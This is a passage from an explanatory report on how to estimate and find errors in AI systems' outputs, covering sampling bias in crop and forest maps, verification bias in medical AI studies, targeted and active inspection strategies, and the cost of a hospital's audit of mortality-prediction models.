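| 250 | 89.9% |
| 500 | 86.4% |

This method tried to balance the sample using the map and the sites' locations, but it didn't use the true selection chances. A persistent error of about 2 points per 100 kilometres probably explains the method's decline. More checks made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the truth, so they missed it more often. With 250 checks, 94% of the intervals that used the true chances contained the right answer, as did about 95% of those from another method that worked without the true chances but balanced the sample specifically for the west-to-east trend. Good statistical adjustment can therefore replace known chances in some cases, but in practice checkers can't tell whether it has worked, because most of the true answers are missing.

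Checks repeated over time cause similar problems, because one month's errors tend to resemble the previous month's. *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space* (2026) adapts the method to such data.

### What map-makers do

Map-makers have well-established guidelines for this kind of sampling. Sialelli and colleagues describe stratified random sampling as the widely recommended general-purpose design. It needs enough points in each class, and the points are weighted based on their chance of selection. Sialelli and colleagues also describe ways to share the cost. One set of more than 21,000 sampled locations around the world, built for the European Union's Copernicus programme, has been used to validate at least two global land-cover maps.

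Some teams choose their groups to find out where a map fails as well as how often. Orlowski, Sabo and colleagues (2026), in *Is sub-metre resolution necessary for cocoa mapping?*, compared cocoa maps of Côte d'Ivoire at 2,821 points that people had interpreted independently. They grouped the points by tree cover density and landscape fragmentation, and scored the maps by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. A model using half-metre images scored 0.92 overall and above 0.90 in every group, while one using ordinary 10-metre images scored 0.76 overall. The gap widened in more fragmented landscapes, which a single overall error rate wouldn't have shown, however precise. A buyer could therefore pay for detailed images only where they help most.

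Many published maps fall short of the guidelines. Sialelli and colleagues report that map-makers rarely release their reference data and often leave out the standard errors of their accuracy figures. A reader who sees only "95% accurate" can't tell whether the figure comes from 40 checks, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or from 4,000, with a margin of less than 1.

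## What goes wrong when only convenient or flagged cases are checked?

Even 4,000 checks can give a misleading error rate if the checkers didn't choose the cases at random. To save money, they may visit only places that are easy to reach, or check only the cases the AI system flagged.

### Fields that are easy to reach

Teams who collect crop labels in the field tend to drive along roads and skip small or remote parcels. Map-makers then often score the resulting crop map by *cross-validation*. They split the labels into, say, five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. The test labels come from the same trips as the training labels, so the score measures the map's accuracy in the places the teams visited.

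*Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) measured how misleading such scores can be. The study used three regions in France, one in Slovenia and one in Germany, where farmers declare the crop on each parcel when they claim EU subsidies. These declarations let the researchers calculate a map's true score. The model had to identify each region's most common crop, which was maize in the German region and vines in the other four.

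The team scored the maps by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, here the common crop and everything else. For each class,

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + falsely mapped + missed)

Suppose 260 of 1,000 parcels are vineyards. The map labels 208 of them correctly and wrongly labels 52 other parcels as vineyards. F1 is 0.80 for vineyards and 0.93 for everything else. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.86, and it weights both classes equally, however rare one of them is.

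Zaytar and colleagues then simulated six collection practices that earlier surveys had documented. Each simulated campaign collected 1,000 labels. They compared the cross-validation score with the true score on 5,000 parcels drawn at random from the whole region.

| Teams favour | Smallest overstatement of macro-F1 in any region | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels near roads | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Parcels near settlements | −0.01 | +0.01 |
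| Low-lying land | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| Gentle slopes | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| One pilot region | +0.01 | +0.17 |
| Large parcels | +0.03 | +0.20 |

Roadside collection barely distorted the score in these regions, but favouring large parcels or a single pilot region distorted it a lot. A biased sample is misleading only if the model performs differently in the places the teams missed. In the German region, Osnabrück, the model's performance apparently didn't differ much, since no practice overstated the score by more than about 0.03.

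These figures are near the upper end of the overstatement each practice is likely to cause. Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large overstatements, and they reported each practice at the strength that produced the largest overstatement. But real campaigns often combine several practices, and the simulations didn't test combinations.

Many researchers try to make cross-validation stricter by splitting the labels by location, so that fewer test parcels sit next to training parcels. In each region's worst case, the team split the labels into blocks 5 kilometres wide, and the score was still up to 0.18 too high. The test parcels were farther from the training parcels but still mostly large.

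### Giving some labels more weight

Checkers who know each site's chance of selection can correct for uneven selection by weighting the sites. Crop campaigns rarely record those chances, so Zaytar and colleagues estimated them. They trained a second model on summaries of satellite data to tell the labelled parcels from a random sample of the region's parcels. Each labelled parcel's weight is (1 − q) ÷ q, where q is the model's estimate of the probability that the parcel belongs to the labelled group. A parcel with a q of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, while one with a q of 0.1 gets a weight of 9 because it resembles land that the teams mostly missed.

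The team used these weights in the correction step of prediction-powered inference, which reduced the worst average error from 0.18 to 0.07. Weighting the cross-validation results directly, without the map's predictions for the rest of the region, worked almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the weights.

Those errors are averages over many simulated campaigns, but a real map-maker usually has only one. For a single campaign, the typical error across all regions and practices fell from 0.057 to 0.040, a much smaller improvement. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true score in only 89% of campaigns.

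Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few labels can determine most of the result. The *effective sample size* measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size of 1,000 equally weighted labels is 1,000. If 10 of the labels have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 1, it is about 85, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 85 equally weighted labels.

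This loss of precision can cancel the benefit of better weights. When Zaytar and colleagues used the true selection chances instead of estimated ones, the average bias fell further, but the typical error in a single campaign rose slightly, to 0.043. In some of the worst cases, the effective sample size fell to about 12 out of 1,000.

The weighting also assumes that, among parcels that look alike in the satellite data, the model is as accurate where the teams didn't go as where they did. Suppose farmers in remote valleys plant beans between their rows of maize, and the satellite summaries don't capture the difference. The model may make more mistakes in those valleys, but no weighting of the roadside maize fields will reveal them.

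### Roadside labels in Kenya

Zaytar and colleagues also applied the method to a Kenyan dataset that people had collected with helmet-mounted cameras while travelling along roads. Each photograph supplied two labels, crop for the field in view and non-crop for the camera's own position. Every non-crop example was therefore road, although trees cover 44% of the area the map was meant to describe.

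Ordinary cross-validation gave a macro-F1 of 0.93, and splitting the labels into blocks lowered it to 0.76. The weighted estimate was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.82. That estimate is weakly supported because the 2,478 labels had an effective sample size of only 20, and 8 labels carried half of the weight. The weights also overcorrected, giving trees and shrubs 89% of the total when they cover 63% of the land.

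Nobody knows the true score, because no register covers the area. The evidence that 0.93 is too high is much stronger than the evidence that 0.61 is right. The top of the interval is well below 0.93, and the weighted estimate was lower than the cross-validation score in all 30 repeated runs. For two other Kenyan datasets, the weighting changed the score by less than 0.1, and the intervals were consistent with no change.

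Roadside labels can therefore be adequate in one place and badly misleading in another. Zaytar and colleagues cite earlier work that found roadside labels can be good enough for mapping cropland if the roads pass through the full range of growing conditions. Along the roads in the Kenyan study, the team found mostly fields and road surfaces to label, and very little forest.

### When the AI's answer decides who gets tested

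In medicine, the result of the test under study often determines who gets the reference test. Doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks clear, because a biopsy is invasive. If researchers calculate the scan's accuracy only from patients who had the biopsy, their estimate will have verification bias.

Studies of medical AI often check only selected cases. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of ways to diagnose thyroid lumps, found this problem more often than any other source of bias. Usually only patients who have surgery get a diagnosis from tissue, so AI results from these patients are likely to be too optimistic, according to the review. Appeals against moderation decisions are also a selected sample, since they come mostly from people whose posts a platform removed.

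To see how large the bias can be, suppose an AI system with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. Everyone it flags gets the reference test, and so does a random 5% of the rest.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 | 575 (80 ill, 495 healthy) |
| Unflagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 | 471 (1 ill, 470 healthy) |

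Among the tested people, the system flagged 80 of the 81 who were ill, which suggests a sensitivity of 99%. It left 470 of the 965 healthy people unflagged, which suggests a specificity of 49%. The system actually misses one ill person in five and wrongly flags one healthy person in twenty. A hospital that relied on the figures from tested people would think it misses almost nobody and wrongly flags half of all healthy people.

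In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that is still widely used. Here it gives the same result as inverse-probability weighting, the method used for the forest sites. Each tested unflagged person represents about 20 people, so the 1 ill person becomes 20 and the 470 healthy people become 9,405. The sensitivity is then 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%, and the specificity is 9,405 ÷ (9,405 + 495), or 95%.

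Both figures are now right, but the sensitivity depends on a single missed case. Another random 5% might have contained none, or three.

| Missed cases in the sample | Chance of this result | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 6% | 57% |

The corrected specificity stays at about 95% in every row, because 20 or 40 more ill people make little difference among more than 9,000 healthy ones.

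Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found published results that were just as fragile. One study of a self-collected swab for detecting cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the reference examination, which found no cases that the swab had missed. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 missed cases, and seven or eight more or fewer would have changed its sensitivity of 65% by only about 3 percentage points.

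The number of missed cases found is therefore a better guide to the reliability of a corrected sensitivity than the size of the study is. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test, mostly those with high scores. Its corrected accuracy was about as uncertain as the accuracy from a study of 100 people who all had the reference test.

### When doctors choose whom to test

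The correction assumes that the unflagged people who were tested are typical of all unflagged people. This was true in the example because they were chosen at random. In ordinary care, a doctor has a reason for testing them, so they may not be typical.

A prostate screening study shows how badly the assumption can fail. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who had each taken three screening tests. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, and doctors chose him because separate software had marked something suspicious on his scan. The correction has to use his biopsy to estimate how many of the other 220 men had cancer, even though he seemed more likely than they were to have it.

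Doctors' choices can also distort precision. In the worked example, the unadjusted precision (80 of 575, or 14%) was correct because everyone flagged had the reference test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision stays unbiased if the screening result alone determines who gets the reference test, but not if other information about the patient also affects the choice. For example, if doctors sent only flagged patients with symptoms for a biopsy, a larger share would turn out to be ill.

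Selective testing can even lead a model to rank patients in reverse order of risk. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to predict who would need a blocked artery treated, using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The training data came from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

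The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among the catheterized patients. Among more than 42,000 patients who had no such test, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting a major heart problem within 30 days. In that group, patients the models rated as safer were more likely to have such a problem.

The likely explanation is how doctors choose whom to test. They usually catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal result as a warning sign. The model is then wrong about untested patients, for whom a normal ECG is reassuring.

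The comparison isn't perfect, because the outcome was a procedure in one group and a heart problem in the other. But that difference can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on heart attacks, which often show up on an ECG, scored 0.68 to 0.71 in the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which may not show up, scored 0.31.

Schubert and colleagues also tested weighting in a simulation. Weights based only on the model's inputs left the AUROC at 0.38. Weights that also used the doctors' other reasons for testing raised it to 0.64. A hospital can make this correction only if somebody has recorded those reasons.

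### Testing some people the system didn't flag

Day and colleagues recommend giving the reference test to a randomly selected share of people with negative results. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, tested this approach on an algorithm that searches medical records for breast cancer that has come back. Checking a result means reading the patient's full record. The team had read every record, so they could compare estimates from samples with the true values.

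The algorithm caught 63% of the recurrences within three years of diagnosis. Tang and colleagues repeatedly simulated reading the records of all flagged patients and 125 random unflagged ones. The resulting estimates of sensitivity averaged 66%, close to the true figure, but 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%. A sample of 125 contained only about two missed recurrences on average. Using the first 75 records to decide which risk groups to sample more heavily didn't consistently make the estimates more accurate.

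A small random sample therefore removes the bias but doesn't measure sensitivity precisely. In the screening example, estimating sensitivity to within 10 percentage points would take about 3,100 tests among the 9,425 unflagged people. If the 471 tests found no missed cases, the hospital could still say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 60 unflagged people were ill, so the sensitivity was at least 57%.

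The hospital should also record how it selected each person for testing. Suppose doctors order the test for 30 unflagged patients because of their symptoms, and the hospital then tests a random 5% of the remaining unflagged patients. Each of the 30 should count once, and each randomly chosen patient should count 20 times. If the records don't separate the two groups, an analyst may count each missed case the doctors found as 20, which would make the system look much worse than it is.

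If only a few results are missing, researchers can calculate the best and worst cases instead. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, which tested software that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes. The software flagged all 25 patients whom a specialist judged to need a referral, but 15 unflagged patients had no complete specialist report. Sensitivity falls from 100% to 96% if one of those 15 needed a referral, and to 62.5% if all of them did. This method doesn't assume anything about how doctors chose whom to check, but it's useless when most results are missing. In the screening example, 8,954 people went untested, so the worst-case sensitivity is below 1%.

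Follow-up records are a cheaper way to find missed cases. A cancer registry, for example, can show which women developed breast cancer after a clear mammogram. But only seven of the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) had linked women with negative results to a registry. The other six reported only the cancers that screening had detected.

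Follow-up is often a weaker reference standard than a biopsy because some cancers grow too slowly to appear in the registry during the follow-up period. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Giving even a few women with negative results a biopsy would show how much the registry misses.

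### Places that nobody can reach

Checkers need a plan for remote places before they start, because weighting can't make up for places with no checks. Suppose a map is correct at 95% of the sites in the accessible four-fifths of a province, and nobody has visited the rest. The map's accuracy for the whole province could be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

A few expensive visits would narrow this range considerably. If inspectors flew to 30 random sites in the remote fifth and found the map correct at 24 of them, the estimate for the whole province would be 92%. The small remote sample would add a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points, because the remote area is a fifth of the total.

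Where flights cost too much, detailed aerial images can replace some visits if the claim is about something visible from above. Zaytar and colleagues suggest that software could also identify accessible places that resemble the poorly sampled ones. This would spread the weight over more labels, but it again assumes the map is equally accurate in places that look alike. If none of these options is available, the map-maker can still publish the 95% figure, but only for the accessible four-fifths of the province.

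## Which cases should be checked first to find the most errors?

A good sample for measuring an error rate can be a poor way to find errors. In the forest example, inspectors with 400 visits could best estimate the number of clearings by making 359 of them to unflagged sites. They would find about 10 errors this way, 8 of them false alarms and 2 of them missed clearings. If they made all 400 visits to flagged sites, they would find about 80 errors.

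*Targeted inspection* means sending checkers where errors seem most likely, to find errors rather than estimate how common they are. The 80 errors found at flagged sites would all be false alarms, so inspectors still have to decide which kind of error they want to find. If missed clearings matter more, they could visit sites next to the flagged ones. If half of the missed clearings are among 5,000 such sites, as assumed earlier, 400 visits would find about 20.

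### Where five classifiers disagree

In *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes*, Sharma and Motai (2026) asked where a drone or field crew should go if it can visit only 15 places on a land-cover map. They made their maps from hyperspectral images, which record light in a hundred or more narrow bands.

Each map combines five classifiers, each trained on its own random tenth of the labelled pixels, and shows the majority's answer. A pixel's uncertainty is the share of the ten pairs of classifiers that disagree about it. If four classifiers label a pixel as maize and one labels it as soy, four of the ten pairs disagree, so the uncertainty is 0.4. If all five agree, the uncertainty is 0.

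Each visit covers a square of 15 by 15 pixels. A greedy rule adds up the uncertainty in each candidate square and picks the square with the highest total. It then ignores the pixels already covered and picks again, until it has 15 squares. These squares are guaranteed to cover at least 63% of the uncertainty that the best 15 candidate squares would cover.

| Scene | Error rate, all pixels | Error rate, most uncertain tenth | Errors covered by 15 visits | Best result without using uncertainty |
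|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Pines (farmland) | 22.8% | 59.3% | 53.0% | 30.7% |
| Salinas (farmland) | 5.8% | 38.1% | 45.7% | 7.6% |
| Kennedy Space Center (wetland) | 22.9% | 65.9% | 56.7% | 21.3% |
| Pavia University (urban) | 8.9% | 44.1% | 31.8% | 4.8% |
| LongKou (farmland) | 2.2% | 17.3% | 27.2% | 1.5% |
| HanChuan (rural-urban fringe) | 12.6% | 56.5% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| HongHu (farmland) | 17.5% | 66.1% | 4.0% | 0.7% |

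In each scene, the most uncertain tenth of pixels had 2.6 to 7.9 times the scene's average error rate. The share of errors covered varies so much mainly because the scenes differ in size. In the HongHu scene, 15 squares cover less than 1% of the image, but 80% of the labelled pixels inside them were misclassified. In the Kennedy Space Center scene, only 2% of the pixels had labels, so even random visits to labelled ground covered 21% of the errors.

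Scoring the whole square was important because one uncertain pixel among reliable ones doesn't justify a visit. On Salinas, a rule that went to the single most uncertain pixel each time covered only 5.6% of the errors, compared with 45.7% for the greedy rule.

Nobody visited the sites in these benchmark images. Sharma and Motai compared the maps with existing labels and counted every error inside a square as covered. They also restricted the simulated visits to labelled land. When the rule could select squares anywhere, it covered none of the known errors on Salinas or the Kennedy Space Center scene, because the classifiers disagreed most about unlabelled land. Visits there might have been useful, but the benchmarks have no labels there to test this.

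### Diagnoses that skip review

People can use the same idea to choose which cases to leave unchecked. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a small AI model that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The same model then receives only the evidence, without the diagnosis or reasoning, and rates whether it is sufficient for a diagnosis. Clinicians skip the half of the cases with the highest ratings and review the rest.

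In 551 cases of common acute illnesses, the model got 88 diagnoses wrong. Clinicians would have checked 275 of the cases, including 85 of the wrong diagnoses. The other 276 would have been accepted without a check, and 3 of them were wrong (98.9% correct). Accepting a random half without a check would have missed about 44 errors.

Halving the number of reviews probably saves less than half of the clinicians' time, because the remaining cases are harder. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure that time. They also used past records, so their study doesn't show how clinicians would handle a queue in which nearly a third of the proposed diagnoses are wrong.

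The method needs a test before each use, so the proposed procedure has a hospital first try it on 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses. The hospital accepts diagnoses without review only if it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of them are right. If one run of the model fails this test, the hospital can try accepting the cases in which five runs agree. If that fails too, clinicians review everything. On a harder set of cases from nine groups of specialties, only 55% of the diagnoses were correct in the half of cases the method accepted. The procedure sent every one of these harder cases to clinicians in all 200 simulated trials, even with the target lowered to 90%.

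### Stopping when the answer is clear

Checkers can also save effort by stopping once they know enough. *A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (Wang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a rule that searches insurance claims for diagnosis codes indicating intentional self-harm. The rule isn't an AI model, but checking it takes the same work, because someone has to read each patient's notes.

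The reviewers read charts in batches of ten, five flagged by the rule and five not. After each batch, the team updated its estimate of the rule's precision and a 95% interval around it. The team planned to stop once the whole interval lay above or below 75%, the lowest precision it would accept.

| | After 120 charts | After all 530 charts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% (47–72%) | 63% (58–69%) |
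| Sensitivity | 93% (21–94%) | 82% (49–92%) |

The interval fell below 75% after 12 batches, so the team could have skipped 410 charts, or 77%. It read them anyway to see how stopping early would have affected the results. Precision barely changed, but 120 charts provided very little information about sensitivity, because the stopping rule was based only on precision. A team that cares about missed cases also needs a stopping rule for sensitivity, which would usually require many more charts. Stopping early also saves less reading when the true precision is close to the threshold, because it then takes more charts for the interval to exclude the threshold.

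Software that highlighted relevant words reduced the median reading time from 11.4 to 6.0 minutes on the charts used for comparison. Wang and colleagues warn that highlighting may draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the notes.

### Preventing harm on a travel budget

Finding the most errors isn't always the best use of a visit. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces for hazards, offers unusually good evidence because one of its programmes chose some workplaces to inspect at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

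They then used machine learning to estimate how well other ways of choosing workplaces would have worked. Inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections did. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Either approach could have been worth up to $850 million over the decade studied. These are estimates from past data, since OSHA didn't try either approach.

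*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) explains that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces and tend to favour those with bad injury records. A bad record may reflect hazards that the employer has since fixed. Even a current hazard may not justify a visit if the employer won't respond to an inspection. For AI claims, this suggests ranking cases by how much a correction would help as well as by how likely an error is. For example, a doubtful diagnosis can be checked later if correcting it wouldn't change the treatment.

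Travel costs also affect the ranking. Suppose a remote site has a 40% chance of containing an error and costs $1,000 to visit, while a roadside site has a 10% chance and costs $100. For $1,000, inspectors can visit one remote site and expect to find 0.4 errors, or visit ten roadside sites and expect to find 1. Inspectors who maximize errors found per dollar will therefore tend to keep returning to the places that are easiest to reach.

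Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping on a Budget*, studied a similar trade-off for the data used to train maps. Togo's agriculture ministry surveys only 2,000 households a year. It has a small budget for extra ones, and reaching remote regions costs more. One option is to buy the cheapest samples until the money runs out. Another rewards coverage of each region or type of land, by minimizing the sum over all groups of

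group's share of the population ÷ √(number of samples from the group)

If two regions have equal populations, adding five samples to a region that has 4 lowers this sum about 70 times as much as adding five to a region that has 100. The poorly sampled region is the better choice even if each household there costs ten times as much to reach.

Betti and colleagues tested how well such scores predict a map's accuracy before anyone collects the data. For US population density, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.38 for the number of samples and 0.54 for a score based on types of land cover. A score based on administrative boundaries reached only 0.35, so the choice of groups matters. The study was about improving a map rather than finding its errors, but inspectors could use a similar score to avoid spending the whole budget on cheap sites.

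### Confident errors and neglected groups

Checking the most uncertain cases first will only by luck find errors where the AI system is confidently wrong. In the Indian Pines dataset, all five classifiers agreed on 53% of the labelled pixels. The published error rates imply that about 6% of those pixels were misclassified, and that these made up about 15% of all the errors. Someone visiting the more doubtful pixels would find these errors only if they happened to be nearby.

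The share can be larger farther from the training pixels. When Sharma and Motai tested the method there, it found 3 times as many errors on LongKou as the best method that ignores uncertainty, down from 11 times as many. The classifiers can make the same mistakes, as can two maps made by similar models.

Qiu and colleagues found the same problem in 181 liver cancer cases. With complete records, 1 of the 91 accepted diagnoses was wrong. When the researchers removed the imaging reports, 14 of the 91 were wrong, and running the model five times often produced the same wrong diagnosis. The pre-launch test would have stopped nearly all of these attempts to skip review, but only because it used cases with known diagnoses.

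According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules. It also misses dangerous firms that underreport injuries or haven't yet had a serious accident.

Targeted checking can neglect whole groups of cases. On the Pavia University scene, the greedy rule sent most visits to one dense patch of uncertainty. When Sharma and Motai required one visit in each part of the labelled area, the share of errors covered fell from 31.8% to 13.0%. On HongHu, the same requirement reduced that share by less than one percentage point.

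In medicine, the neglected group may be patients with a rarer disease. All 91 accepted liver cases with complete records had the more common type of cancer. In a larger set with more of the rarer type, the accuracy of the accepted half fell from 99% to 88%. If clinicians never review accepted cases, they won't notice a similar drop in accuracy among their own patients.

The error rate among targeted visits also can't be used as the overall error rate. On HongHu, 80% of the inspected pixels were wrong, compared with 17.5% of all labelled pixels. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this, because the greedy rule gives most places no chance of a visit. This resembles verification bias in medicine, except that here the checkers create the bias on purpose.

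### Checking uncertain cases more often

*Active statistical inference* is a compromise. It checks uncertain cases more often than others but gives every case some chance. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this with prediction-powered inference. Each case contributes

prediction + (truth − prediction) ÷ chance of being checked

to the estimate, and an unchecked case contributes only its prediction. The estimate is the average over all cases. As in inverse-probability weighting, dividing by the chance keeps it right on average, even if the predictions are poor.

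The estimate is most precise when each case's chance of being checked is proportional to the typical size of the AI system's error on it. Nobody knows that size in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use the system's uncertainty instead. For a yes-or-no question, they double the smaller of the system's probabilities for yes and no. A prediction of 50% gets an uncertainty of 1 and a prediction of 95% gets 0.1, so the first case is ten times as likely to be checked.

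This can go badly wrong if the system is overconfident. If a case has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being checked and the check finds an error, that error counts as 5,000. To prevent this, Zrnic and Candès mix in an equal chance for every case. With 500 checks for 10,000 cases, an equal chance would be 5%. If half of the checks are assigned this way, every case has at least a 2.5% chance of being checked, and no error counts as more than 40.

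In the best experimental results, the method saved 80% or more of the checks that ordinary random sampling would need. Some of this saving comes from using the predictions at all, rather than from choosing which cases to check.

Poor uncertainty scores can cancel the benefit of choosing cases by uncertainty. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used a model trained on very little data to decide which voters to survey about a presidential candidate. Choosing voters by the model's uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing them at random. The researchers then estimated how reliable the scores were and moved closer to random sampling when they were unreliable, which gave better results than either method.

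In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) adapt each case's chance of being checked to comparisons between groups. Their example compares how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40. Younger patients are scarcer in the data, so checking one of them can improve the comparison more than checking an older patient. In tests on chest X-rays, the method was about as precise as random sampling that used nearly three times as many checks.

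### Reserving some checks for random cases

A simpler rule is to use most of the checks on the cases most likely to be wrong and the rest on a random sample of the other cases. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 claims and marks 1,000 of them as uncertain. If 30% of the uncertain claims and 1% of the confident ones are wrong, there are 390 errors, or 3.9% of all claims. The table compares four ways to use 500 checks, with claims chosen at random within each group.

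| Plan | Uncertain claims checked | Confident claims checked | Errors found | Margin for the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all claims | About 50 | About 450 | About 20 | ±1.7 points |
| Active sampling | 190 | 310 | About 60 | ±1.1 points |
| Targeting with a reserve | 400 | 100 | About 121 | ±1.8 points |
| Targeting only | 500 | 0 | About 150 | Unknown |

Reserving 100 checks means finding about 29 fewer errors than the 150 that pure targeting would find. But it estimates the error rate almost as precisely as the plain random sample and finds six times as many errors.

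The reserved checks also test whether the confidence scores are reliable. If 5% of the confident claims were wrong instead of 1%, they would contain 450 errors instead of 90. Checkers who looked only at uncertain claims would see no difference, but the 100 reserved checks would find about five errors instead of one.

A reserve of 100 is still small, because up to about 270 of the 9,000 confident claims could be wrong even if checking it revealed no errors. Doubling the reserve to 200 would narrow the margin to ±1.3 points but reduce the number of errors found to about 92.

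## What does it cost to audit a clinical AI system?

The work of testing an AI system depends on more than the number of cases to check. A hospital also has to extract the system's predictions, find doctors who know the patients, and persuade them to answer questions. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports how long each step took when Stanford's hospitals audited two models in 2021 and 2022, before most hospitals used generative AI.

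Both models estimate a patient's chance of dying within a year, so that doctors can talk with the patients most at risk about the care they want near the end of life. Epic, the company that makes Stanford's electronic record software, built one model, which uses 46 facts about each patient, such as age, diagnoses and blood results. Stanford built the other, which uses more than 13,000 and runs only for patients in hospital. The team tested both models on general hospital wards and cancer wards, and also tested Epic's in primary care.

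### Asking doctors instead of waiting for deaths

The team didn't want to wait years to see which patients died, so it used doctors' judgment as the reference standard. It asked them the "surprise question": would you be surprised if this patient died within a year? In primary care, where patients are healthier, the question covered two years. If the doctor answered no, the team counted the patient as high-risk.

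The team chose its sample sizes to test calibration, which compares the number of high-risk patients with the number the model predicts. The ideal ratio is 1. If the true ratio was 1, the team wanted a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.34. This formula reproduces its sample sizes:

answers needed = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.151²)

Here p is the expected share of high-risk patients. An interval of that width requires the logarithm of the ratio to have a standard error of 0.151.

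| Setting | Expected share at high risk | Answers needed | Answers used to test Epic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 20% | 176 | 338 |
| General wards | 40% | 66 | 305 |
| Cancer wards | 70% | 19 | 150 |

The cancer wards needed so few answers because most of their patients were at high risk. But 19 answers would have been far too few to measure sensitivity. Only about 13 of the 19 patients would be high-risk, so an estimated sensitivity near 50% would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

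In primary care, Lu and colleagues asked each of 79 clinicians about up to five of their recent patients, chosen at random, and offered every clinician a personally addressed bag of chocolates. Seventy replied, and the team received 344 of the 386 answers it wanted (89%). On the general wards, where it also offered chocolates, it received 76%. The team considers the chocolates and good relations with the doctors crucial to these response rates, though it had no comparison group without chocolates. On the cancer wards, two doctors who co-wrote the study answered for the patients in their care.

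### Where the 115 hours went

The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, and primary care took the longest. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* gives 115 hours as the time it took to audit both models, but the totals for the three settings add up to about 340 hours.

| Task in primary care | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Processing and analysing the data | 41 |
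| Organizing the chocolates | 26 |
| Asking clinicians for answers | 25 |
| Calculating the sample size | 25 |
| Answering the questions and recording the answers | 9 |
| Getting ethics approval to link clinicians with their patients | 9 |
| Everything else | 10 |
| Total | 145 |

Most of the audit work fell to people who could extract data, write code and organize the requests. Organizing the chocolates took almost three times as long as answering the questions. A doctor needed only about a minute per patient, so doctors' time wasn't the main cost.

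Lu and colleagues give no cost in dollars. At an assumed $100 an hour, the audit's 115 hours would cost $11,500, slightly more than visiting one forest plot in interior Alaska. Repeating the audit would cost less, because about 40 of those hours were spent rewriting code and presentations.

The audits required about three weeks of full-time work for one person but took eight to ten months to complete. Getting ethics approval, for example, took nine hours of work spread over more than five weeks. The two cancer doctors could answer only about patients they saw while on hospital duty, so collecting their answers took seven months. Lu and colleagues think a hospital with established procedures could finish in a few weeks.

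### High precision, low sensitivity

| Setting and model | Patients flagged | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 9% | 83% | 37% |
| General wards, Epic | 11% | 76% | 20% |
| General wards, Stanford | 38% | 80% | 69% |
| Cancer wards, Epic | 21% | 88% | 27% |
| Cancer wards, Stanford | 75% | 82% | 89% |

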